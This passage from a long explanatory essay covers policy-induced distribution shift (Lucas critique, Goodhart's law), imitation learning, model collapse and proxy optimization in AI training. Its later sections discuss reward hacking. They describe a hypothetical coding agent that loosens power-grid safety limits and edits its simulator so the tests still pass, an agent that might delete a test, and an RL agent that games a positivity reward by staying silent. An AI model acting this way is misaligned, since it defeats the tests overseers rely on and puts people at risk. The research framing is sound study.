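The government in this example chose a familiar inflation rate, not an extreme one. Inflation of 5% had occurred in one year out of seven, and the line was right about all of those years. But people had not *expected* 5% in any of them, so nobody had observed that rate together with that expectation. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because it would also have lacked this combination.

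With best-of-n, the problems are in the tail, among the top scorers, so weak selection is fairly safe and a tester can look for them there. In this case, even a small policy change is enough to make the relationship fail. If the government had chosen 4% instead of 5%, the gain would have been smaller but would still have disappeared completely.

The new policy makes 5% inflation only seven times as common, but the density-ratio bound doesn't apply because the effect of 5% inflation depends on how often the government chooses it. Performative prediction allows for this kind of dependence in general. Lucas explained that it arises in an economy because people try to forecast what the government will do.

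People's responses can also make a policy's effect larger than the old data suggest. Lucas gives the example of a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. A well-regarded study had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that companies expected them to be permanent. But a company that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect predicted by the standard method. In the most extreme case, the ratio was about 7. Lucas expected a more realistic model of delays to reduce these figures somewhat, but the standard method would still be off by a large factor.

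### Goodhart's law and British monetary targets

Charles Goodhart wrote *Problems of monetary management: the UK experience* while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published it in 1975. According to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, the paper contained the original form of Goodhart's law, which is that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

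An explainer from Lancaster University illustrates Goodhart's law with wedding rings. A government that wants slower population growth might restrict ring sales, but people would marry without rings, and they don't need to marry to have children. Rings never caused births, whereas surprise inflation did lower unemployment in the Phillips curve example. Goodhart's sentence covers both cases, which is one reason later writers divided the law into several mechanisms.

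In a famous British case, the government tried from 1980 to bring down inflation by setting targets for the growth of sterling M3, a measure of money that included most bank deposits. The target for 1980–81 was 7–11%, but sterling M3 grew by nearly 20%. Inflation fell anyway, from about 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983.

Part of the overshoot came from the end of an earlier control, the "corset", which until June 1980 penalized banks whose deposits grew too fast. Banks got around it by arranging loans that didn't appear in their own accounts. When the corset ended, much of this lending returned to the banks' books and the measured money supply jumped. The control had changed what the measure meant, much as Goodhart's law would predict.

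Tim Congdon, a defender of monetary targets, recalls that a large body of research in the 1980s led most economists to believe that the demand for money had become unstable. Some took this as a reason to stop watching the money supply. But Ericsson, Hendry and Prestwich (1997) extended a model of British money demand, built on data for 1878–1975, to the years 1976–1993. The model's parameters stayed constant once it included suitable measures of deregulation and of what people gave up by holding money.

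So the targets may not have destroyed the underlying relationship. Britain deregulated its banks in the same period, and that alone could have upset a simple rule linking money to spending. Even so, anyone setting a target would have needed to know in advance how much deregulation would change the demand for money. The episode is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than its fame suggests, because so much else changed at once.

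### How much the critique matters in practice

Most economists accept Lucas's logic, but it doesn't establish how much people will change their behavior when policy changes. If they change it only slightly, the old relationship remains accurate enough to use. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, reports that Keynesian economists took this position in the 1970s and 1980s and used data to decide whether the critique mattered in each case.

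For a long time the data seemed to count against the Lucas critique. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also pointed to many studies that counted against it for particular relationships. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), discounted models with questionable specifications and found that the apparent support for the critique vanished.

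These reviews are only as reliable as the tests in the studies they cover. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) applied a standard test to data from a simulated economy built so that the critique was quantitatively important. The test couldn't detect it in samples of the size economists usually have.

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (a 2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2005), Rudebusch ran a similar experiment with realistic policy changes. The US Federal Reserve had clearly changed its behavior. By one estimate, it raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation in 1960–1979, and by 1.53 points in 1987–1997. Rudebusch simulated 60 years of data from economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, and he changed that rule halfway through. He then fitted a *backward-looking* model, which predicts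 inflation and output only from past values, and tested whether its coefficients differed between the two halves.

The test had a false-alarm rate of 5%. Across the various rules and economies, it typically detected the shift in about 6% of runs, and never in more than 15.8%. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%. The coefficients moved very little, so he doesn't attribute the low detection rates mainly to a weak test. On this view, the critique is correct, but America's actual policy changes were too small, or people's responses too muted, for it to matter much. Rudebusch warns that the same models may be unsuitable for judging policies outside historical experience.

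Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, dispute this. To keep the simulated economies stable, Rudebusch had raised the 0.81 to 1.1, so the central bank always responded to inflation by more than one for one. Lubik and Surico instead simulated a change from a weak response, 0.4, to a strong one, 1.5. In their economy the weak response makes inflation and output much more volatile, so a backward-looking model's errors are over twice as large before the change as after it. The usual test assumes that the errors stay the same size. Correcting for this raised the chance of detecting the shift from 9% to 45% in the inflation equation and from 3% to 17% in the output equation.

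These detection rates determine how much we can learn from a study that finds no shift. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a relationship has shifted. If the test detects a shift 9% of the time and has a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result lowers that chance only to 49%. With a detection rate of 45%, it would fall to 37%. The long list of studies that found no shift is therefore weak evidence against the critique.

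Lubik and Surico also tested actual US data for 1960–2005. The usual test found no break in the equations for inflation and output, but the corrected test found breaks, which they date to 1981 and 1983. The timing fits the Federal Reserve's tougher stance on inflation under Paul Volcker, who became its chairman in 1979. Their simulation shows that such a change could produce breaks like these, but it can't establish that policy caused them, because only policy changed in the simulation and the real economy may have changed in other ways around 1980.

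### Models with deeper parameters

Lucas proposed modeling how people's behavior depends on policy. In the invented economy, the fitted line fails under the new policy, but the equation that includes expected inflation still holds, so an economist who knew that equation and how people form expectations could have predicted every row of the table. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to build models from *deep parameters*, which describe people's preferences and the available technology and should stay the same when policy changes.

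Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of a policy only if it follows a rule people understand. If a government improvises, nobody can say what people will expect, so no model can predict their response. A government that wants to know how citizens will react therefore has to tell them what it plans to do.

It is also hard to know whether a parameter is deep. In Lucas's version of the Phillips curve, the number corresponding to the invented economy's 0.5 shrinks when inflation becomes erratic, even though the 0.5 looks like a fixed feature of that economy. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999; revised version published 2003) tested some of these models against US data, comparing a backward-looking model with two versions of a forward-looking one. The forward-looking model's equations come from the plans of households and firms that anticipate the future.

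The forward-looking models did worse than the backward-looking one. Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether each model changed at known dates, such as October 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures. Both forward-looking versions failed every test at the 5% level, while the backward-looking model passed them all. They also fitted each model to data up to 1979 and used it to predict later inflation one quarter ahead. The backward-looking model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation. For the simpler forward-looking version the correlation was −0.90, so it tended to predict low inflation when inflation was high.

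When Estrella and Fuhrer let the data choose the date of the break, they also rejected the backward-looking model's stability, though much less decisively than that of the forward-looking models. Lubik and Surico's results suggest that the backward-looking model may have passed some tests only because they were weak. The forward-looking models' failures are harder to explain away, because a poor fit usually makes a break more difficult to detect. A theory about people's plans protects a model from the Lucas critique only if it describes those plans correctly, and the theories in these early forward-looking models apparently didn't.

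### Predicting a new policy from past surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, found a way to predict the effects of a new policy rule without choosing a particular model. They assume that people care about the path of interest rates they expect, but not about why they expect it. A new rule should then have the same effects as a set of announcements under the old rule that leads people to expect the same path. If economists can estimate those effects from past announcements, they can predict what the new rule would do.

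Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points even though the central bank responds. The bank raises its interest rate by 1 point this year, and people expect the rate to be half a point higher than normal next year. An economist wants to know what inflation would have been this year if people had known that the bank would leave rates alone. Past surprises show that

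- a 1-point rise this year alone lowers this year's inflation by 0.4 points;
- an announcement of a 1-point rise next year lowers this year's inflation by 0.6 points.

Removing the bank's response therefore adds 0.4 points for this year's rate rise and 0.3 for the half-point rise people expected next year, so inflation would have gone up by 2.7 points. An older method, which Sims and Zha proposed in 1995, cancels each rate rise with a new surprise in the year it occurs. It gives 2.4 points for this year because people in that calculation still expect next year's rate rise. The 0.3-point difference is the kind of error Lucas warned about.

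In principle, the method requires a separate kind of surprise for every future period, but real data contain only a few. McKay and Wolf used two well-known series of US interest-rate surprises, one with fairly brief effects on rates and one with more gradual effects. For each alternative rule, they looked for the combination of these surprises, all arriving at the start, that came closest to satisfying the rule. For a shock that reduces investment, they could accurately approximate several different rules, but not one that holds the interest rate fixed.

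The result also requires effects to be proportional, so that a change twice as large has twice the effect, whatever state the economy is in. This is often a reasonable approximation when a central bank adjusts how strongly it responds to ordinary ups and downs in the economy. McKay and Wolf say the method is less suited to policies that move the economy's long-run position, such as a change in the inflation target. The invented government that raised average inflation from 3% to 5% would therefore have needed another way to predict the result. The method can also fail when policymakers know things that the public has to work out from their actions, because a new rule then changes what people learn from any given interest rate.

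## Models trained to imitate or predict

Developers train a purely imitative model on records of what people did, and it learns to do each thing about as often as they did. It has no score to maximize and doesn't rank its options, so nothing pushes it toward strange ones. A perfect imitator would keep every density ratio at exactly 1, and in the same situations it would cause no more harm than the people it copied.

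Language models start out as imitators, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. If imitation doesn't push models toward rare situations, developers could avoid much of the problem by stopping after this stage. But real models imitate imperfectly, and users rarely want an average sample of what people would have written.

### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

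In *behavior cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, developers record an expert's actions and train a model to predict them. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver, which almost always show the car in the middle of its lane. If the model steers slightly wrong, the car drifts toward the shoulder, a position the recordings barely cover, and the model is more likely to make another mistake there. These mistakes can take the car into a state nobody tested, even though no search was involved.

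*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's bound on how much worse than an expert a model that imitates it can perform. Suppose the model disagrees with the expert at an average rate of *ε* per step, measured in the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the model's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²*ε*. With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.001, that is 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the excess would be at most *Tε*, or 0.1.

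The worst case is possible because *ε* is an average over steps. A model that errs 10% of the time on the first step and never on the other 99 has an average error rate of 0.1%. If a wrong first step ruins the whole run, an average of 10 steps per run are ruined. If the model instead errs 0.1% of the time at every step, and any mistake ruins that step and all later ones, the average is about 4.9.

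Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which adds examples of how to recover:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

The extra cost is then at most about *uTε*, plus a constant. Here *u* is the largest extra cost one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right afterwards, and *ε* is the error rate in the states the model itself reaches. If *u* is 1 and *ε* is still 0.001, the first term is back to 0.1. On a mountain road, where one wrong turn can end the trip, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. The error rate may also rise, because the model now has more kinds of states to learn. The expert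 also has to be available throughout. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that people find it hard to give good corrections when control of a robot keeps switching between them and the model.

### When longer tasks need no extra data

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) removes much of the gap between plain imitation and DAgger by counting errors per run instead of per step. If the model and the expert start from the same state, they visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. If that chance is 0.1% and a ruined run adds at most 100 to the loss, the expected loss is at most 0.1.

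They then prove that the standard method for training language models reduces this chance at a rate that need not depend on the length of the task. Leaving out constants, suppose 1,000 demonstrations reduce the error per step to 0.001. Under the older analysis, the model could go wrong in up to 10% of 100-step runs, for a loss of 10, while under the new one it could go wrong in about 0.1% of runs, for a loss of 0.1. Under the same conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in general.

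The conditions are demanding:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's behavior exactly. Otherwise, the remaining error can again grow with the length of the task.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
- The expert must always act the same way in the same state. With an expert who acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, even if the expert is available for questions. People writing text seem closer to this case.

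In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer tasks made little difference for a simulated walker and an Atari game. But they mattered when a model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer series required a more complex network.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous. A model can choose exactly the same chess move as an expert, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. For example, a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% at each step reaches nearly 14 after 100 steps.

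Their proof uses two systems that the model can't distinguish using the recordings. Each system's expert keeps that system stable but would destabilize the other. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than every policy the researchers had trained.

There are ways around this result. Developers can have the model commit to several actions at a time, or use *diffusion policies*, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise. Both helped in the simulation. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states can also prevent the growth. But if the system is unstable to begin with, in some cases no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth.

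### Measurements on language models

In the simplest model of a long task, every step has the same probability of success and a single mistake fails the whole task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks for AI agents, says the chance of success then falls exponentially as the number of steps grows. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693.

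Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that a model's probability of making a mistake changes over the course of a task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first word. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns in at least half of its attempts.

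Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy from long histories but not the loss from errors in them. This second loss may result from good prediction, because a transcript full of wrong sums is evidence that the next sum will be wrong too. A model that predicts the most likely continuation should therefore make more mistakes.

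Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes models aim for success instead of a likely continuation. The models may also have just worked out each turn afresh, since deleting the earlier turns helped models that don't reason. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only went up by 1 each turn stayed accurate under conditions where the running total had failed.

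Drift also occurs in models of very different data. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tested a model that generates stock-market messages, each based partly on its earlier messages. Over 500 messages, the gap between its output and real data grew to 3.1 times its initial size. Further training reduced the accumulated excess by 26%.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the working histories of software agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, setting those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet against those of two smaller student models trained to copy it. The distance between the histories fell slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising after that. Different histories aren't necessarily worse, since a bug can have more than one good fix. But they also found that training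 on recoveries helped. They let the student start a task, had the expert take over at a random point, and trained only on the expert's part of successful attempts. The larger student then solved 40% of the problems in a standard test, up from 31.2%. When they trained on the student's part as well, it solved only 31.8%.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a method closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher was picked at random to act, and the student always learned from the teacher's answer. The student acted more often as training went on. Compared with plain imitation, this raised the share of problems solved from 22.9% to 27.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 23.4% to 29.8% for one with 8 billion.

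Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student was from its teacher in the states the student reached on its own. With plain imitation, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With their version of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. A developer who checked the plain imitator only on the teacher's recordings could have missed this rise. Both students were small, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much today's best agents drift.

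### Asking a predictor for something rare

Even a perfect imitator will produce rare outputs if people ask for them. Suppose someone wants an answer that passes a certain test, and *S* is the event that it passes. If *p*(*y*) is how often the model would normally give answer *y*, Bayes' rule gives

P(*y* | *S*) = *p*(*y*) P(*S* | *y*) / P(*S*) ≤ *p*(*y*) / P(*S*).

If one answer in a million passes a test, conditioning on passing can make an answer up to a million times as likely as before. Choosing the best of a million samples has the same limit. The most direct way to get a passing answer is to keep drawing until one passes, which takes a million draws on average. When the test is to score in the top millionth, the result is exactly a quantilizer with *q* = 10⁻⁶. A good enough predictor could do the same in a single step, with no visible search.

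A prompt often sets a weaker condition than it seems to. If a prompt begins "Here is a correct proof", the model predicts what follows those words in human writing, which is sometimes a wrong proof. Developers can set a stricter condition by labeling each training example with its result and then asking for a high one. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if the requested result is far better than any in the data, the training does not determine how the model will behave.

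The second problem is luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates it with a gambling game at which such models fail even with unlimited data. Suppose one action always earns 5, while another earns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise loses 10. The gamble loses 8.9 on average. But everyone in the records who earned 100 had gambled, so a model asked for 100 will gamble every time.

Developers also use conditioning in training by sampling answers from a model, keeping the successful ones, and training the model to imitate them. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that the exact version of this method never lowers the success rate, but the improvement may be tiny. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After imitating its successes, it chooses the first action 49.5% of the time and the second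 50.5%, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Russo calls the method conservative because the optimization problem it solves heavily penalizes actions the original model rarely took.

That description fits less well when success is rare. Russo shows that the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. If only one action succeeds and the model takes it one time in a million, this ratio is about a million, and the new model takes that action every time. The success rate rises, as the theorem implies, but the outcome is good only if the test measures what people want. Russo similarly warns that counting every result above some threshold as a success can increase the improvement but may not match the true objective.

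Mild selection becomes strong when repeated, even though each round looks like ordinary imitation. If developers keep the best-scoring tenth of a model's answers, train a new model on them, and do this six times, the final model will produce answers like the top millionth of the original model's, provided each model copies its training data faithfully.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that asking a powerful predictor for more help with hard problems always means conditioning on something less likely, which raises the risk that an accurate prediction is unsafe. One reason is that a surprising text is evidence about who wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one text in 10,000 comes from an AI with bad intentions. If a human writes a certain kind of brilliant plan once in a million texts and the AI once in a hundred, then about half of such plans come from the AI. A predictor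 asked for one would imitate that AI about half the time, although it had hardly ever done so before.

### Staying close to an imitator

A model trained with a KL penalty is also a conditioned predictor. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the optimal policy is the original model updated on the assumption that its output is good, with higher-reward outputs treated as more likely to be good. The penalty measures the policy's distance from a model of people, so it may not keep the policy as close to actual human behavior as developers hope.

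Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can have a very small KL divergence from an imitator and still have an infinite one from the people being imitated. This can happen when people never do something but the imitator gives it a small probability. An imitator has to give many such actions some probability, because its data can't rule them out.

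Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data and prefers short ones. Consider two explanations of human behavior:

- People will go on acting as they always have.
- People will go on acting as they always have until the first day of 2040, and will then do whatever maximizes a certain score.

Both explanations fit all the data so far equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down as a program, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. A policy that follows the second explanation then has a KL divergence of at most about 20 bits from the imitator, however long it acts. Over a million steps, that averages at most about 0.00002 bits per step. More data doesn't help much, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

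They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 *nats* (units based on natural logarithms) per conversation. Ten nats are enough to let the agent do in every conversation something that Mixtral does in only one out of 22,000.

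With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

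Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, and they note that Mixtral itself is fairly unlikely to behave this way. The imitator was fairly harmless by itself. The trouble began when reinforcement learning searched for behavior to which the imitator still assigned some probability.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, the policy is simple because maximizing a score is simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, and real networks may rule out strange explanations that it would keep.

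Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a replacement. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If three explanations assign an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator never takes it. A policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed, with high probability, to be at least as close to the people the imitator learned from. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

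### Models trained on their own output

Repeated imitation without selection instead removes rare cases. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to this in 2024 by training each new model on the previous one's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the resulting *model collapse* mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

Suppose a phrase appears once in 1,000 sentences, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the one before. The first set of generated sentences has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase, and a model trained without it can't produce it. After ten generations, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 84%. Something similar happens when researchers repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous fit. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a result in which the curve's variance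 shrinks to zero, so every sample ends up at a single point.

A collapsed model produces fewer unusual outputs but still receives just as many unusual inputs. For example, a medical model that no longer represents a rare disease will still be used on patients who have it, and will probably treat them as if they had a common one.

Keeping the original data prevents much of this. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that models tend to collapse when each generation's output replaces the real data. It also found that models of several sizes and types avoided collapse when each generation's output was added to the real data instead. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) considers a mixture of real and generated text the more realistic case for future models.

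*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work arguing that collapse persists even when models train on a mix of real and synthetic data, and that accumulating data only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still do worse than one trained only on real data.

The example with the rare phrase suggests how both sides could be partly right. If the original 1,000 sentences stay in the training data and each generation adds another 1,000, the phrase can never disappear from the data. But after ten generations it may appear only once in 11,000 sentences, and if no later model produces it, its share will keep falling.

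## How hard practical AI systems optimize

Most current AI systems fall somewhere between a perfect imitator, which never ranks its options, and *argmax search*, which picks the highest-scoring option out of everything possible. Developers first train these systems to imitate text and then use reinforcement learning to make them score well, and the systems consider only a tiny fraction of what they could do. The classic arguments about extreme outcomes are mostly about argmax search, so how far they apply depends on how close real systems come to it.

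### Perfect optimization of a fixed goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyze an agent that does argmax search. A designer gives it a proxy once, before it knows anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly what each policy would lead to and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy depends only on outcomes, so it makes no difference how the agent brings them about. (Imitation training is different, because it scores the actions themselves.)

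One definition of catastrophe compares a robot that behaves randomly with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random score of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest, and little of the present world might survive. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *v* somewhere between the levels of these two robots.

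Their main theorem concerns how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if average performance is to stay at or above *v*. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/*a*) × *D*(*v* ‖ *s*).

Here *s* is the average true value that results from maximizing a random goal, plus half its standard deviation. *D* is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one landing heads with probability *v* and the other with probability *s*. For each outcome, there is a chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and *a* is the highest of these chances.

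The factor 1/*a* appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in each of the many environments the agent might face. If *v* is 0.5, *s* is 0.001 and *a* is one in a million, then *D* is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

Half a megabyte is smaller than a typical photo file, so the theorem would not rule out a safe proxy with these numbers. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They consider a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. Describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and a plan that covers every contingency might need millions or billions of them.

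But describing an outcome in full takes much more information than pointing to some safe outcome. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. That might be true if almost every possible record is random noise, but then a short rule against noise would exclude most of the unsafe outcomes.

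The theorem doesn't account for short rules, because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one is good doesn't help predict the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups, with equal value inside each group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays just as large, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are all attainable in the same environments. If a group instead contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the rest, then at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and 1/*a* falls from a million to about 1.6. Human preferences seem closer to this case, since people who want a working power grid don't care which of countless possible log files it produces.

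The mechanism is still plausible when a proxy omits something important. In the main example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

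Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. Under a mild condition, however few bits a proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy within that limit and some level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than one that knows nothing. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", but it shows only that such a combination exists. A developer with a particular proxy still doesn't know whether optimizing it helps or when to stop.

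Marklund and colleagues describe their results in the abstract as applying to any objective that current industrial methods produce. In the conclusion, they are more careful about the systems trained on those objectives. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then freeze it, and a frozen model doesn't explicitly maximize anything while in use. They leave the question of when such models are safe to future work.

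### What training does to rare outputs

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the training process itself. Policy gradient methods adjust a number for each output, called its *logit*, which determines the output's probability. In the simplest case, where outputs have no features in common, the logit of an output *y* changes at the rate

*π*(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − average reward].

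An output with a high reward but a tiny probability therefore gets only a tiny increase in probability. Suppose a flawed output has a reward of 1 and its only alternative has a reward of 0. The table shows how long the flawed output takes to reach a probability of 50%, in the formula's units of time.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 54 |
| 0.1% | 506 |
| One in a million | About 500,000 |

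For rare outputs, the time is roughly proportional to how rare they are, so an output that is 20,000 times rarer takes about 20,000 times longer. Rarity gives much less protection at the exact optimum under a KL penalty. In the earlier example with three answers, making the bad answer 20,000 times rarer only meant that *β* had to be about four times lower before that answer took over. Training that stops early may never get near the optimum.

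Shang and colleagues prove a more general result, which also covers outputs that share features. Suppose the proxy is wrong only about a set of outputs whose total starting probability is at most

2*ε* / (*Δ* e^(10*B*²*T*)).

Up to time *T*, the probability of any event then differs by at most *ε* between the policy trained on the proxy and the one trained on the true reward. *Δ* is the proxy's largest error on those outputs, and *B* is the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers that represents an output in the model.

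The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With *B* = 1, *Δ* = 1 and *ε* = 0.01, it is about one in a million at *T* = 1 and one in 24 billion at *T* = 2. Both values of *T* represent very little training. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of the better one is only 62% at *T* = 1. It reaches 90% at about *T* = 6.6, but by then the permitted probability is about 3 × 10⁻³¹, and no developer could show that a flaw is that rare.

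The table suggests that the real protection may be much better than the proven minimum. That minimum has to hold even in the worst case, where a rare output becomes more likely along with common ones that share its features. For example, a coding agent rewarded for slightly loosening a test might also become more likely to delete the test, though it had hardly ever done so before.

The theorem also simplifies practice by assuming a single prompt, a simple linear model and exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples, and a one-in-a-million output has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100,000 samples. This could add protection early in training, but an occasional lucky sample can also matter more than the theorem allows.

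The mechanism that holds back rare flaws also holds back rare good answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are mediocre, with a reward of 0.6, one in 1,000 is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.301, so the push toward mediocre answers is about 200 times as strong as the push toward the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring those outputs too low can then speed up learning, so some reward errors are beneficial. For the same reason, giving credit for partly correct answers can backfire when the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones.

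Whether a reward error does damage therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the reward. Shang and colleagues used this to design new measures of reward-model accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. In tests with several families of language models, the new measures usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

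### New abilities or familiar ones made common

If training mostly strengthens what a model already does fairly often, testers could find many of the resulting failures by sampling the original model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested that premise on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. It measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models solved more problems than the originals when *k* was small, but fewer when *k* was large.

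Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 10% of attempts. Training raises this rate to 90% on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63% of the problems on average and the original solves 10%. From 12 attempts onward, the original model solves more on average. With 100 attempts, it solves nearly all ten, while the trained model still solves only seven.

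The study also found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that the original models set the limit on what training had achieved. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Success after many attempts is an imperfect measure of ability, because a lucky guess also counts as a success. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone guessing at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Guessing is much less likely to explain success on coding problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

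The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite view for curriculum training, in which the model practices on easier tasks before harder ones. This order could expand the range of problems the model can learn to solve. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts. Training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to reinforce. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to one in 1,000, training on the hard problem can begin.

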